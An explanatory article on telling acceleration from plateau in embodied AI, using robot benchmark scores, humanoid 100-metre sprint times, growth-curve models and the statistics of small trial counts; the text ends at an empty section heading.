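# Acceleration or plateau in embodied AI: what a few benchmark results can show

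## What do acceleration and plateau mean for robots?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts in the physical world, or in a simulation of it, through a robot or vehicle. It includes the software of a robot that loads a dishwasher, but not a chatbot that explains how to load one. These systems sometimes improve several-fold between tests a year apart. Observers may disagree about whether such a jump is the start of rapid growth or a burst that will soon fade. Part of their disagreement can be about words, because the meanings of "fast", "accelerating" and "plateau" depend on the measure.

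Embodied AI is loosely defined. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) place it where classical robots and AI agents overlap, and they concede that the name is partly marketing, meant to set recent work apart from older robotics. Some companies prefer "physical AI" for much the same thing. People also disagree about what a robot is. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) counts self-driving cars and drones, but the leading international robotics association excludes them, as VerWey (2026) points out in *Physical AI*. So a statistic about "robots" may or may not include them.

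Four kinds of work make up most of the field: legged robots that walk, run and keep their balance; manipulation, which is handling objects with a gripper or hand; driving systems that steer vehicles through traffic; and language models that turn a person's description of a task into code that moves a robot. Intuition is a bad guide to which of these is hard. In Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, says that robots can perform acrobatics that few humans can, but struggle to pick up a Coke can.

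### How a robot benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. LIBERO, a typical example, has 130 tasks for simulated robot arms. *DIVA* (2026) describes the usual test as 40 of these tasks, in four groups of ten. In one group, the robot must tell two identical bowls apart by position alone. Another group varies the object, a third varies the goal in an unchanged scene, and the last requires several actions in sequence.

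In *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025), the robot attempts each task 50 times from different random starting conditions. An attempt ends when the simulator registers success or when time runs out, which counts as failure. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. With 40 tasks, there are 2,000 attempts, so 1,500 successes would give a success rate of 75%.

*How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* argues that robots need to be tested while they act, rather than on recorded data with an answer key, as in image recognition. A robot's small errors accumulate, and recorded data can't show whether the system would notice and correct them. The paper describes the two remaining options, simulations and real tests. Simulations are easy to repeat but leave out sensor noise and get physical contact wrong. Real tests are slow, since someone has to put everything back in place after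 each attempt, and they measure hardware and software together.

Even on a fixed benchmark, scores depend heavily on the settings. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), a model trained only on LIBERO succeeds in 74.4% of attempts at a very high effort setting (roughly, how much the model reasons as it works) and in 21.9% at a low one. The model is the same at both settings, so this 3.4-fold difference isn't progress. Anyone comparing last year's score with this year's needs to know whether the settings stayed the same.

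### Four curves

Arguments about continued growth are usually about which curve the scores follow. Let $y$ be the measured performance and $t$ the time in years. $a$ and $b$ are constants, with different meanings in each formula.

- **Linear:** $y = a + bt$. Performance starts at $a$ and gains the same amount, $b$, every year. The graph is a straight line.
- **Exponential:** $y = ae^{bt}$, where $e$ is about 2.718. Performance starts at $a$ and grows by a constant factor in each equal period. It doubles every $0.69/b$ years, and the graph gets steeper and steeper.
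- **Logistic, or S-curve:** $y = L/(1 + ae^{-bt})$. Here $L$ is the ceiling, $a$ fixes how far below the ceiling the curve starts, and $b$ is the early growth rate. The curve rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens towards $L$.
- **Power law:** $y = ax^b$. The quantity $x$ is usually an input, such as the number of training examples, and $b$ fixes how strongly $y$ responds to it. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line.

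The exponential and logistic formulas are those in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review of forecasting methods by Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023).

The logistic curve causes most of the difficulty because it is almost impossible to tell from an exponential in its early years. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) show why in *Sigmoids behaving badly*. The curve's rate of growth is $k(1 - y/L)y$, where $k$ is the early growth rate (the $b$ above). When $y$ is tiny compared with $L$, the bracket is close to 1, so the curve grows at a rate of about $ky$, in proportion to its present size, as an exponential does.

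The same thing follows from the formula for the curve. Far below the ceiling, $ae^{-bt}$ is much larger than 1, so the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and $y$ is roughly $(L/a)e^{bt}$. The logistic is lower than this exponential by exactly the fraction $y/L$. At 2% of the ceiling the gap is 2%, which is too small for a robot test with 50 attempts per task to detect, but at half the ceiling it is 50%.

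The table shows three invented systems, each with a success rate of about 2% in year 0. The linear one gains two percentage points a year, and the exponential one doubles every year. The logistic one, with $a = 50$, has the same early growth rate as the exponential one but a ceiling of 100%.

| Year | Linear (%) | Exponential (%) | Logistic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.8 |
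| 2 | 6 | 8 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 10 | 32 | 24.2 |
| 5 | 12 | 64 | 39.0 |
| 6 | 14 | 128 | 56.1 |
| 7 | 16 | 256 | 71.9 |

The exponential column reaches 128% in year 6, which is impossible for a success rate. Growth in a success rate must eventually slow because the rate cannot exceed 100%. Running speed and the length of task that a system can complete have no such built-in maximum, though physics or cost may impose one.

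The horizontal axis of a power law is effort instead of time. Suppose a robot arm fails 40% of the time after 1,000 training demonstrations, and every tenfold increase in demonstrations halves the failure rate (an exponent of about −0.3). The failure rate then falls to 20% after 10,000 demonstrations, 10% after 100,000 and 5% after a million. How fast it falls over time depends on how quickly the laboratory collects demonstrations. If the laboratory multiplies its data by ten each year, the failure rate halves every year. If it instead adds 9,000 demonstrations a year, the first halving takes one year, the second takes ten and the third takes a hundred.

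Economists see this relationship in the falling costs of technology. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) contrasts Moore's law, an exponential fall in cost with time, with Wright's law, a power-law fall in cost with cumulative production. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) notes that the two coincide as long as cumulative production grows exponentially. When that growth slows, Wright's law predicts that costs will fall more slowly over time, even though the learning process hasn't changed.

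### Accelerating on which scale?

Acceleration means that gains per unit of time grow. A plateau is a period in which those gains shrink towards zero. Neither term means much without a stated scale for measuring the gains.

The exponential column accelerates when measured in percentage points, with yearly gains of 2, 4, 8 and 16. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal factors, its growth is constant because the result doubles every year. Both descriptions are correct. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) remarks that people usually expect change to follow a straight line. People who have only the first two results, 2% and 4%, therefore tend to extend them in a straight line, which leads to 12% in year 5, while steady doubling leads to 64%.

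Acceleration on a logarithmic scale is a much stronger claim, because it requires the growth factor itself to rise. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) discusses a family of curves whose rate of growth is $kA^r$, where $A$ is capability, $k$ is a constant and $r$ is the strength of the feedback from present capability to further growth. Growth is linear when $r = 0$ and exponential when $r = 1$. When $r = 1/2$, capability grows as the square of time (1, 4, 9, 16, 25). The gains rise (3, 5, 7, 9) while the growth factors fall (4, 2.25, 1.78, 1.56), so the series is accelerating on a linear scale but slowing on a logarithmic one. Growth accelerates on both scales only when $r$ is above 1.

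The logistic column is more awkward still. Measured in points, it accelerates until it reaches half its ceiling, between years 5 and 6, and slows afterwards. On a logarithmic scale it slows from the very beginning. And on a third scale it does neither. Divide successes by failures to get the odds: these double every year, from 0.02 to 0.04 to 0.08 and so on, with no bend anywhere. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) recommends plotting the equivalent ratio for new technologies, the share already reached against the share still to go, for exactly this reason. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, therefore turns a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% into a straight line. (The choice of score can bend a curve in other ways as well.)

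### Three kinds of plateau

Plateaus cause a second confusion, since at least three different things go by that name.

Benchmark scores can plateau because they are close to the maximum. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran six publicly released robot models on LIBERO and got average success rates between 96.5% and 98.1%. Next year's models can therefore gain only a few points, however good they are. The same models' scores differed more on LIBERO-Plus, a variant that changes the camera angle, lighting, layout and other conditions. NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7 fell from 97.9% to 75.1%, while Physical Intelligence's π0.5 fell from 96.5% to 85.3%. π0.5 was thus about ten points ahead on LIBERO-Plus, despite scoring slightly lower on LIBERO. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) makes a similar point about the near-perfect scores, that success under ideal conditions does not imply robustness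 in the real world.

A method can reach a plateau, where more data or tuning helps less and less, on hard tests as well as easy ones, until somebody finds another approach. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) describes this as the mature phase of a technology, which lasts until another innovation replaces the technology or new features allow further development. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to language models. It splits their progress into two S-curves, one for base models and one for the later "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. On this account, each curve levels off, and the total keeps rising only if another advance of similar size arrives. The S-curves fitted past results far better than the two alternatives tested. But the analysis included few models and measured the fit on the same data used to produce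 the curves, so it is more useful as an illustration of a method plateau than as evidence that one is under way.

Benchmark scores can level off because the benchmark has become too easy or because the method has reached its limit, and the two cases can look identical on a chart. A harder test usually distinguishes them. If newer systems score higher than older ones on it, the old benchmark was the limit. If scores stay level there too, well below the maximum, the limit is probably the method.

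The third kind, which test scores don't measure, occurs when laboratory gains fail to reach deployment, so that robots get better every year but do hardly any more work. VerWey observes that humanoid robots can now complete half marathons and dance at festivals, but rarely exceed human performance in warehouses. Part of the reason is the cost of deployment, which benchmarks don't measure either. In *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*, Jacobs quotes Ani Kelkar, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, who says that the robot itself accounts for only about $20 of every $100 spent on deployment, and that most of the rest goes on safety systems. At that ratio, halving the price of the robot cuts the total cost by 10%. Deployment also takes time. Robert Playter, then chief executive of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, said in January that customers typically need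 two to three years to adjust their operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CES2026* (2026). A real improvement in 2026 might therefore show up in factory figures only in 2028 or 2029, and until then the figures would look like a plateau.

### What to expect next year

The practical question is what to expect next year from a system that did poorly last year and well this year. In the table, the three systems are all at about 4% one year after the start, but at 12%, 39% and 64% five years after the start.

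Forecasts from the same real results also depend on the scale used to extend them. Understanding AI reports that the fastest robot over 100 metres at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing took more than 20 seconds in 2025 and 8.86 seconds in 2026. If the time fell by the same number of seconds again, the 2027 winner would have a negative time, which is impossible. If speed instead rose by the same factor again, the winner would take less than four seconds, which looks doubtful.

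A manufacturer or hospital short of workers must decide years in advance whether to train people, redesign a building or wait for better machines, and the right choice depends on what robots will be able to do by then. Investors have already bet on acceleration. VerWey cites a forecast by Morgan Stanley analysts that the market for humanoid robots will grow from tens of millions of dollars today to 5 trillion by 2050. At a constant rate, that means doubling about every year and a half for 24 years. The pace also matters for safety. Perlo and colleagues point out that embodied systems can injure people directly, that attackers have already used prompts to get past the safeguards on some of them, and that existing rules for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles do not cover the full range of risks. They want mandatory testing and certification, and the rate of improvement determines how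 much time governments have to set these up.

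## What can two results say about the next one?

The humanoid robot Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres at the first World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2025, and an upgraded version won again a year later. Euronews' *Robots sprint and play football at first world games in Beijing* (2025) gives the first winning time as 21.50 seconds, and Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026) gives the second as 8.64. Understanding AI reported 8.86 seconds, which was the record for one day, until the final. To forecast the 2027 winner's time, we choose a scale and extend a straight line through the two winning times.

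Let $g(y)$ be the result $y$ on the chosen scale. For plain seconds $g(y) = y$, and for a logarithmic scale $g(y) = \ln y$. Only one straight line passes through two results a year apart, and its slope is $g(y_2) - g(y_1)$ per year. Another year at the same slope gives

$$g(y_3) = 2g(y_2) - g(y_1).$$

On the scale of seconds, that is 2 × 8.64 − 21.50, or about −4.2 seconds. The table adds three other scales.

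| Scale on which the line is straight | Change from 2025 to 2026 | Forecast for 2027 | Average speed in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 12.86 s less | −4.2 s | impossible |
| Logarithm of time (constant ratio) | time × 0.40 | 3.5 s | 28.8 m/s |
| Speed | 6.92 m/s more | 5.4 s | 18.5 m/s |
| Log-odds of speed (logistic curve with an assumed ceiling of 13 m/s) | odds × 14.6 | 7.8 s | 12.9 m/s |

All four lines pass exactly through both results, so the results give no reason to prefer any of them.

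Choosing a scale doesn't settle the matter either, because the line may bend. Take average speed, with $t = 0$ in 2025 and $t = 1$ in 2026, and add a term for the bend:

$$v = 4.65 + 6.92t + c\,t(t-1).$$

The last term is zero in both 2025 and 2026, whatever the value of $c$, but it adds $2c$ in 2027. With $c = 0$ the forecast is 5.4 seconds, as before. With $c = 1$ the robots speed up more in the second year than in the first, and the winner takes 4.9 seconds. With $c = -3$ progress nearly stops, and the winner takes 8.0 seconds. All three values fit the two results equally well. Acceleration and plateau are both claims about $c$, and two results give no information about $c$, however accurately they are measured.

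### What physics can rule out

Some of the forecasts, such as the negative time, are still plainly wrong, but the reasons come from outside the results.

A robot trying to run 100 metres in 3.5 seconds would probably slip. A runner who covers that distance from a standing start in $T$ seconds must at some point accelerate by at least $200/T^2$ metres per second squared. For 3.5 seconds this is about 1.7 times the acceleration of gravity, so the robot's feet would have to push it forwards with 1.7 times its own weight. Rubber soles on a dry track usually slip before that. A time of 5.4 seconds requires only 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, which is possible without slipping. But a robot that accelerated evenly at that rate would cross the line at about 133 km/h, and robot legs are unlikely to manage that within a year. This argument about speed is weaker than the one about grip because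 it relies on a judgement about engineering.

The forecast of 7.8 seconds looks the most sensible, mainly because somebody put a sensible ceiling into it. With a ceiling of 12 m/s the same method gives 8.3 seconds, with 15 m/s it gives 6.9, and with 20 m/s it gives 5.8. As the ceiling rises without limit, the forecast approaches the 3.5 seconds of the constant ratio. (Longer series sometimes allow a ceiling to be estimated, but two points never do.)

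Engineers know things about the robots that can't be learned from the winning times. According to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026), Guo Yijie, an engineer at Tiangong's developer X-Humanoid, said after the preliminaries that Tiangong accelerated more slowly than Lightning, made by the electronics company Honor, but had a higher top speed. A robot with Lightning's acceleration and Tiangong's top speed would beat both, which is a decent reason to expect at least a small gain in 2027.

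### Which time should count for 2025?

The 21.50 seconds is almost certainly an adjusted time. Under the organising committee's rulebook, *2025世界人形机器人运动会比赛规则* (2025), the times of fully autonomous robots are multiplied by 0.8 and those of remote-controlled robots are left unchanged. Tiangong ran autonomously and won, but Oitzman (2025), in *Inaugural World Humanoid Robot Games step into the spotlight*, reports that it crossed the line third. Yu (2025), in *Humanoid Robots Sprint in Beijing*, gives the times of two remote-controlled robots in the same final as 22.08 and 24.53 seconds. A robot that took 21.50 seconds would have finished ahead of both. Dividing 21.50 by 0.8 gives 26.9 seconds, which fits third place.

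The Beijing Municipal Government (2026) announced that the 100 metres would be fully autonomous in 2026. A time bonus for autonomy would be pointless if every robot were autonomous, so the 8.64 seconds is presumably an unadjusted clock time. If so, autonomous robots became about 3.1 times as fast in a year, rather than the 2.5 times calculated from the official results.

Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) gives another figure for the best time of 2025, "over 12 seconds", although the same newspaper had reported 21.50 seconds a few days earlier. Perhaps someone mistook the improvement of 12.86 seconds for the 2025 time. The table shows how each starting figure changes the forecasts for 2027, with 8.64 seconds as the 2026 result throughout.

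| Time used for 2025 | Straight line in time | Constant ratio | Straight line in speed | Logistic, ceiling 13 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21.50 s (official result) | −4.2 s | 3.5 s | 5.4 s | 7.8 s |
| 22.08 s (fastest on the clock in the final) | −4.8 s | 3.4 s | 5.4 s | 7.8 s |
| 26.9 s (winner's probable clock time) | −9.6 s | 2.8 s | 5.1 s | 7.7 s |
| 12.0 s (the figure from Global Times) | 5.3 s | 6.2 s | 6.8 s | 7.9 s |

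The constant-ratio forecast more than doubles between the lowest and highest rows. The logistic forecast barely changes because the assumed ceiling largely determines it, so its stability is not evidence of accuracy.

The 2026 result also depends on which day is counted. Robots of the same model ran 9.39 seconds on Saturday, 8.86 on Tuesday and 8.64 on Wednesday, according to Associated Press' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026). Using Saturday's time instead of Wednesday's changes the straight-line projection in speed for 2027 from 5.4 seconds to 6.0. Chance probably explains little of the difference between the days. X-Humanoid's *9.32 Seconds* (2026) lists five teams, all apparently running Tiangong robots, between 9.32 and 9.39 seconds on the opening evening, so the machines were very consistent that day. The developer also said it would keep refining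 the robot between rounds. But extending the line through Tuesday's and Wednesday's times would bring the record to zero in under six weeks. The shorter the interval between two results, the more a small disturbance changes the slope of the line between them.

The robots certainly got much faster, since the year's gain is many times larger than the spread within the week. In most robot tests, it is harder to tell even whether the robots improved.

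### How sure is the gain?

Suppose a robot arm succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts at a task one year, and its successor succeeds in 16 of 20 the next. The success rate has risen from 60% to 80%, but 20 attempts are a small sample, and the first arm could easily score 10 or 14 if tested again.

If the attempts are independent, a success rate $p$ measured over $n$ attempts has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. The variances of the two rates add up, so the standard error of the gain (its typical random error) is

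$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{20} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{20}} = 0.141.$$

A 95% interval is calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. It extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, which here is 28 points, so the interval for the 20-point gain runs from about −8 to +48 points. This formula is rough for so few attempts. Newcombe's method, which is better for small samples, gives an only slightly narrower interval of −8 to +44.

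With 200 attempts each and the same success rates, the interval runs from about 11 to 29 points. Ten times as many attempts make the interval only about three times narrower, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attempts. To measure the gain to within five points, the laboratory would need about 615 attempts per system.

The improvement is probably real, even though the interval includes zero. Someone who considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely before seeing the 12 and 16 successes should then put the probability that the newer system is better at about 91%. But the size of the improvement is still almost unknown, and a forecast depends on it.

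Extending the line to forecast the next result makes the error larger. Another gain of 20 points would bring the success rate to 100% in the third year, but this forecast is twice the second result minus the first, so any error in the second result is doubled. The 95% interval for the forecast is plus or minus 41 points with 20 attempts per test, and 13 points with 200. These intervals assume that the success rate keeps rising in a straight line, so they leave out uncertainty about the shape of the curve.

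### Why acceleration is harder to detect than improvement

A third result makes it possible to look for a bend. Let $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ be the results of three yearly tests on the chosen scale, each with an independent random error of variance $\sigma^2$. The latest gain, $y_3 - y_2$, is a first difference with variance $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2$.

Acceleration is the latest gain minus the one before it, which makes it a second difference:

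$$(y_3 - y_2) - (y_2 - y_1) = y_3 - 2y_2 + y_1.$$

The middle result is counted twice, which doubles its error and multiplies that error's variance by four, so the total variance is $\sigma^2 + 4\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 6\sigma^2$. The formula gives the difference between the third result and the straight-line forecast $2y_2 - y_1$, so looking for acceleration means checking whether the third result exceeds that forecast.

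A variance three times as large requires three times as many attempts per test for the same precision. Measuring acceleration also takes three tests instead of two, so it requires 4.5 times as many attempts in total. Giving the middle test twice as many attempts as the others reduces this total slightly. The change in the gains is often much smaller than the gains themselves, and detecting it then takes even more attempts.

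If success rates in three successive years are 40%, 55% and 75%, with 200 attempts each year, the latest gain is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 11 to 29. The improvement is therefore beyond reasonable doubt. The gains grew from 15 to 20 points, an acceleration of 5 points, but the 95% interval for the acceleration runs from about −12 to +22. The results are compatible with strong acceleration, steady progress or a marked slowdown. If the observed rates stayed the same, each test would need about 2,180 attempts, more than ten times as many, for that interval to exclude zero.

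A large change in the rate of improvement is easier to detect in robot racing than in manipulation, where measurements are often imprecise. Three race results as precise as those from Beijing would show such a change quite clearly, because the forecasts differ by seconds, while times within an event vary by tenths of a second. However, there has not yet been a third race under the same rules.

### How many trials do careful researchers run?

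Robot laboratories rarely run 2,000 attempts on real hardware. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), a paper on comparing policies (the programs that turn a robot's observations into movements), gives 10 or 50 as typical sample sizes. Larger samples take too much human effort, and the policies run slowly.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team, 2025) compares large behavior models with policies trained on a single task. Large behavior models are a type of robot foundation model, which learns from demonstrations of many tasks before researchers adapt it to a particular one. The team trained theirs on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. For each combination of task, policy and condition, it ran 50 attempts on real robots, 1,800 in total, and usually 200 in simulation.

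The real trials were blind and in random order. This matters because people set up the scene, score the attempt and decide when to end it, and someone who knows which system is new may unintentionally give it a little more time or place the cup more conveniently. The researchers also controlled the starting positions carefully. They recorded how many steps of a task the robot completed as well as whether it succeeded, so a robot that nearly installs a bicycle part scores more than one that does nothing.

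The team made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates of around 50%. It warns that changing a task's difficulty can easily raise or lower success rates by a lot, so it treats the difference between policies as more important than either rate. If one laboratory reports 40% this year and another reports 80% on a similar-sounding task next year, the doubling may come mostly from an easier task.

Even 200 attempts often weren't enough to show which of two policies was better on a single task. At success rates near 50%, the measured difference between two policies has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 200 attempts each, and about 20 with 50. On 16 simulated tasks from the training, the adapted large models were detectably better than the single-task policies on only three under normal conditions, and on ten when the researchers changed the conditions from those in training.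 Under normal conditions, their overall advantage became clear once the researchers combined the tasks. Averaging over many tasks is therefore a good way to gain precision, provided the tasks stay the same from year to year.

Researchers who can't run thousands of attempts may want to run a few, check the results and continue if the answer is unclear. With an ordinary statistical test, each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If two robots are equally good, and a laboratory applies a test with a 5% false-alarm rate after each of five equal batches of attempts, stopping as soon as it finds a difference, it will wrongly declare a winner about 14% of the time. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* proposes a sequential test that controls the overall false-alarm rate even with repeated checks. In simulations and on real robots, the test needed close to the smallest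 possible number of attempts to reach a decision. In one comparison over several tasks, it saved more than 160 simulated attempts.

Sequential tests make it cheaper to find out which of two policies is better. They don't make two results any more informative about curvature.

### Errors that more trials leave in place

Larger samples reduce random error, but some errors stay the same size or become harder to notice, since a narrow interval looks reassuring.

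Winners are a biased sample, because the best time tends to improve when more robots enter. In 2025, according to Yu, 90 robots entered the 100 metres. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) reports 138% more teams at the 2026 Games. If entries for the 100 metres rose in proportion, there were about 214. Suppose the average robot had not improved, and times in both years were normally distributed with a standard deviation of three seconds. The best of 214 would still be about 0.9 seconds faster than the best of 90. The winning time actually improved by at least 12 seconds, so a bigger field cannot explain much of the improvement. But if a benchmark's best score rises by two points a year, a growing number of entrants might explain the whole trend.

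The same thing happens inside a laboratory. Suppose a team trains ten versions of a policy, all with a true success rate of 60%, and tests each of them 20 times. The probability that at least one succeeds 16 times or more is about 41%. A team that reports only its best version therefore has a good chance of showing the entire gain from 12 to 16 successes without any progress. A fresh test of the chosen version removes the part of its score that came from luck in the first test. But if some training runs produce better policies than others, the best of ten is still a poor guide to what one run usually produces. Toyota's team points out that its error estimates apply to one trained version of each policy and leave out the randomness of training.

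Demonstration videos are even weaker evidence. A robot that succeeds in only 20% of its attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, and its makers need only one success for a video. A video of a robot folding a shirt may therefore look the same whether the robot succeeds one time in five or nearly every time.

The hardware can change too. Global Times' *Chinese humanoid robot Tiangong breaks 100m record again with 8.86-second sprint* reports that the 2026 version of Tiangong had upgraded joints, a lighter structure and a more streamlined body. It also navigated by locating itself on a map, whereas the older version followed the lines on the track. The two winning times don't show how much of the gain came from each change. Forecasting the progress of robot software would require running the new software on the old body, or the old software on the new one. The rules also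 changed in 2026 to exclude remote control. Humanoid.guide's *Tiangong Ultra clocks 9.39 seconds in 100 metre sprint* cautions against comparing the times with human records without fuller information about timing and starts.

Time limits also affect success rates. Toyota's team was surprised that its robots turned a mug the right way up more often in reality than in simulation. The simulator ended each attempt after a fixed time, while the person running a real attempt decided when to stop. When the researchers cut off the real attempts at the simulator's limit, the success rate fell to a similarly low level. A laboratory that relaxed its time limit between one year and the next could therefore report a large gain even if its robot had not changed, and running more attempts would not reveal the error. The best protection is to keep last year's system and test it again beside the new one,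 under the same rules and without telling the operators which is which.

Finally, people tend to notice a benchmark because its score has just jumped. Imagine 50 benchmarks where the true success rate is always 60%, and researchers make 20 attempts on each one every year. By chance alone, six or seven of the 50 will show a gain of 20 points or more. If journalists write only about those, their readers will see rapid progress everywhere. The following year, those scores will mostly fall back towards 60%, and the same readers will see a plateau. More attempts would make these accidental jumps rare, but the benchmarks that really did jump would still not be typical. A sprint time that fell from 21.50 to 8.64 seconds in a year attracts attention partly because most robot tasks have not improved nearly as fast.

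## Can the choice of score change the shape of the curve?

There is no unit for how well a robot clears a table that is as obvious as seconds are for a race. A hypothetical household robot fails at 16% of single steps, such as gripping a plate or opening a drawer, in year 0, and its error rate halves every year. The table shows its progress on four measures. For the last column, the robot has to complete 50 steps in a row without a failure.

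| Year | Success per step | Failures per 1,000 steps | Mean steps between failures | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 160 | 6.25 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 92% | 80 | 12.5 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 96% | 40 | 25 | 13% |
| 3 | 98% | 20 | 50 | 36% |
| 4 | 99% | 10 | 100 | 61% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 5 | 200 | 78% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 2.5 | 400 | 88% |

Success per step appears to plateau, gaining eight percentage points in the first year and a quarter of a point in the last. The mean number of steps between failures accelerates, while failures per thousand steps follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Success on the 50-step task barely rises in the first year, gains 23 or 24 points a year in the middle, and then slows. Someone who saw only that column might report a breakthrough in year 3, although the robot's failure rate fell by the same factor every year.

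### Scores near 100%

A success rate has to flatten as it nears 100%, but the failure rate can keep halving. For a success rate $p$, the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the mean number of attempts per failure, $\frac{1}{1-p}$, also spread out differences near the top of the scale.

| Success rate | Failures per 1,000 attempts | Log-odds | Mean attempts between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 2.20 | 10 |
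| 99% | 10 | 4.60 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 6.91 | 1,000 |

Going from 90% to 99% success adds nine points, and going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one. In log-odds the two improvements are almost equal, at 2.40 and 2.31. Measured in attempts between failures, the second improvement is ten times as large as the first.

Some plateaus remain when the scale changes, however. Progress on LIBERO slowed whether it is measured by success rate, failure rate or attempts between failures. *Beyond Which* (2026) lists success rates of 76.5% for OpenVLA, a robot model from 2024, and 98.5% for ACoT-VLA, from 2026. In between, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives 97.6% for a version of OpenVLA's successor, OpenVLA-OFT. Failures per thousand attempts therefore fell from 235 to 24, a factor of almost ten, and then to 15, a factor of 1.6. Even the mean number of attempts between failures rose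 by less the second time (from 4 to 42, then to 67).

Flaws in the simulator or the scoring may cause some of the last failures. If they made 1% of attempts impossible, the avoidable failures fell from 14 to 5 per thousand in the second period, a factor of 2.8 instead of the 1.6 for all failures. Scoring errors that are harmless at an 80% success rate can matter a lot near 100%. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports three tasks with conflicting success labels among the 10,030 in LIBERO-Plus. At a success rate of 99.9%, there would be only about ten failures, so those three tasks could account for almost a third of them.

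Stretching the scale also stretches the random error. The robot model in *TurboVLA* (2026) succeeded in 1,952 of 2,000 attempts on LIBERO, which is about one failure in 42 attempts. With only 48 failures, the 95% interval runs from roughly one failure in 32 attempts to one in 56. A laboratory would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts.

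### Fifty steps in a row

If every step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, a task of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. For 50 steps, per-step success of 90%, 99% and 99.9% gives whole-task success of about 0.5%, 61% and 95%. For five steps, the results are 59%, 95% and 99.5%. The first tenfold cut in errors raises whole-task success by about 60 percentage points on the long task and 36 on the short one, and the second raises it by about 35 and 4. The same robot's progress can therefore look like a jump on long tasks and a plateau on short ones.

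The length of task that a robot completes half the time has no such limit. It is $\ln 0.5/\ln p$ steps, or about 7, 69 and 693 steps for the three robots, so each tenfold cut in errors multiplies it by about ten.

Steps are rarely independent in practice, because whatever spoils one step often spoils the next. Suppose the lighting is good in nine attempts out of ten, and 99.9% of steps succeed, while in the tenth the robot can barely see and only 90.9% succeed. The average is still 99%, but the robot completes 86% of its 50-step tasks, instead of the 61% it would complete if steps failed independently. For a given average, clustered failures like these lower whole-task success less than evenly scattered ones. They are also harder to fix by retrying, since the lighting is still bad.

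Recovery can change the result even more. A robot that succeeds at each step 90% of the time has a 0.5% chance of completing the 50-step task. If it notices every failed step and gets one independent retry, its per-step success rises to 99% and its task success to 61%, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed than before. A second retry raises task success to 95%.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested how well GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, could control simulated robots in the RoboDojo benchmark, first with the usual step limit and then with ten times as many steps. Success roughly tripled with the higher limit, because the model often detected that a movement had failed and tried another. The original score therefore depended heavily on the step limit.

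Retrying helps only if the robot detects the failure and can still undo it. In one attempt the model spilled a cup of liquid, and setting the cup upright didn't bring the liquid back. In another it wrongly identified a mug as hanging on a peg because the handle overlapped the peg in the camera image. The extra attempts also took time. With the higher limit, an average RoboDojo episode lasted more than three hours.

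### Credit for part of a task

Researchers can score a task as all or nothing, but they can also give credit for completed steps, as Toyota's team did. If the household robot's score is the average share of the 50 steps completed before the first failure, it scores 10%, 23% and 42% in years 0, 1 and 2, while its all-or-nothing success rate rises from 0.02% to 13%. Partial credit would have shown the years of progress leading up to the apparent breakthrough.

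All-or-nothing scoring can also be too generous. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* points out that a slow and jerky robot counts as a full success if it eventually finishes the task. In one example, a robot told to put all the plastic bottles in the bin also put in an orange. Whether that is a success depends on how literally one reads the instruction.

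But partial credit can hide a hard limit. If a task has four equally weighted stages and the robot always fails at the fourth, its score can climb to 75% and stay there, although the robot has never finished the job. How much this matters depends on the task, since clearing three plates out of four is useful but pushing a plug three quarters of the way into its socket is not. Laboratories should report both scores, because partial credit shows early progress and all-or-nothing success shows whether anyone can rely on the result.

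### Measuring the length of tasks

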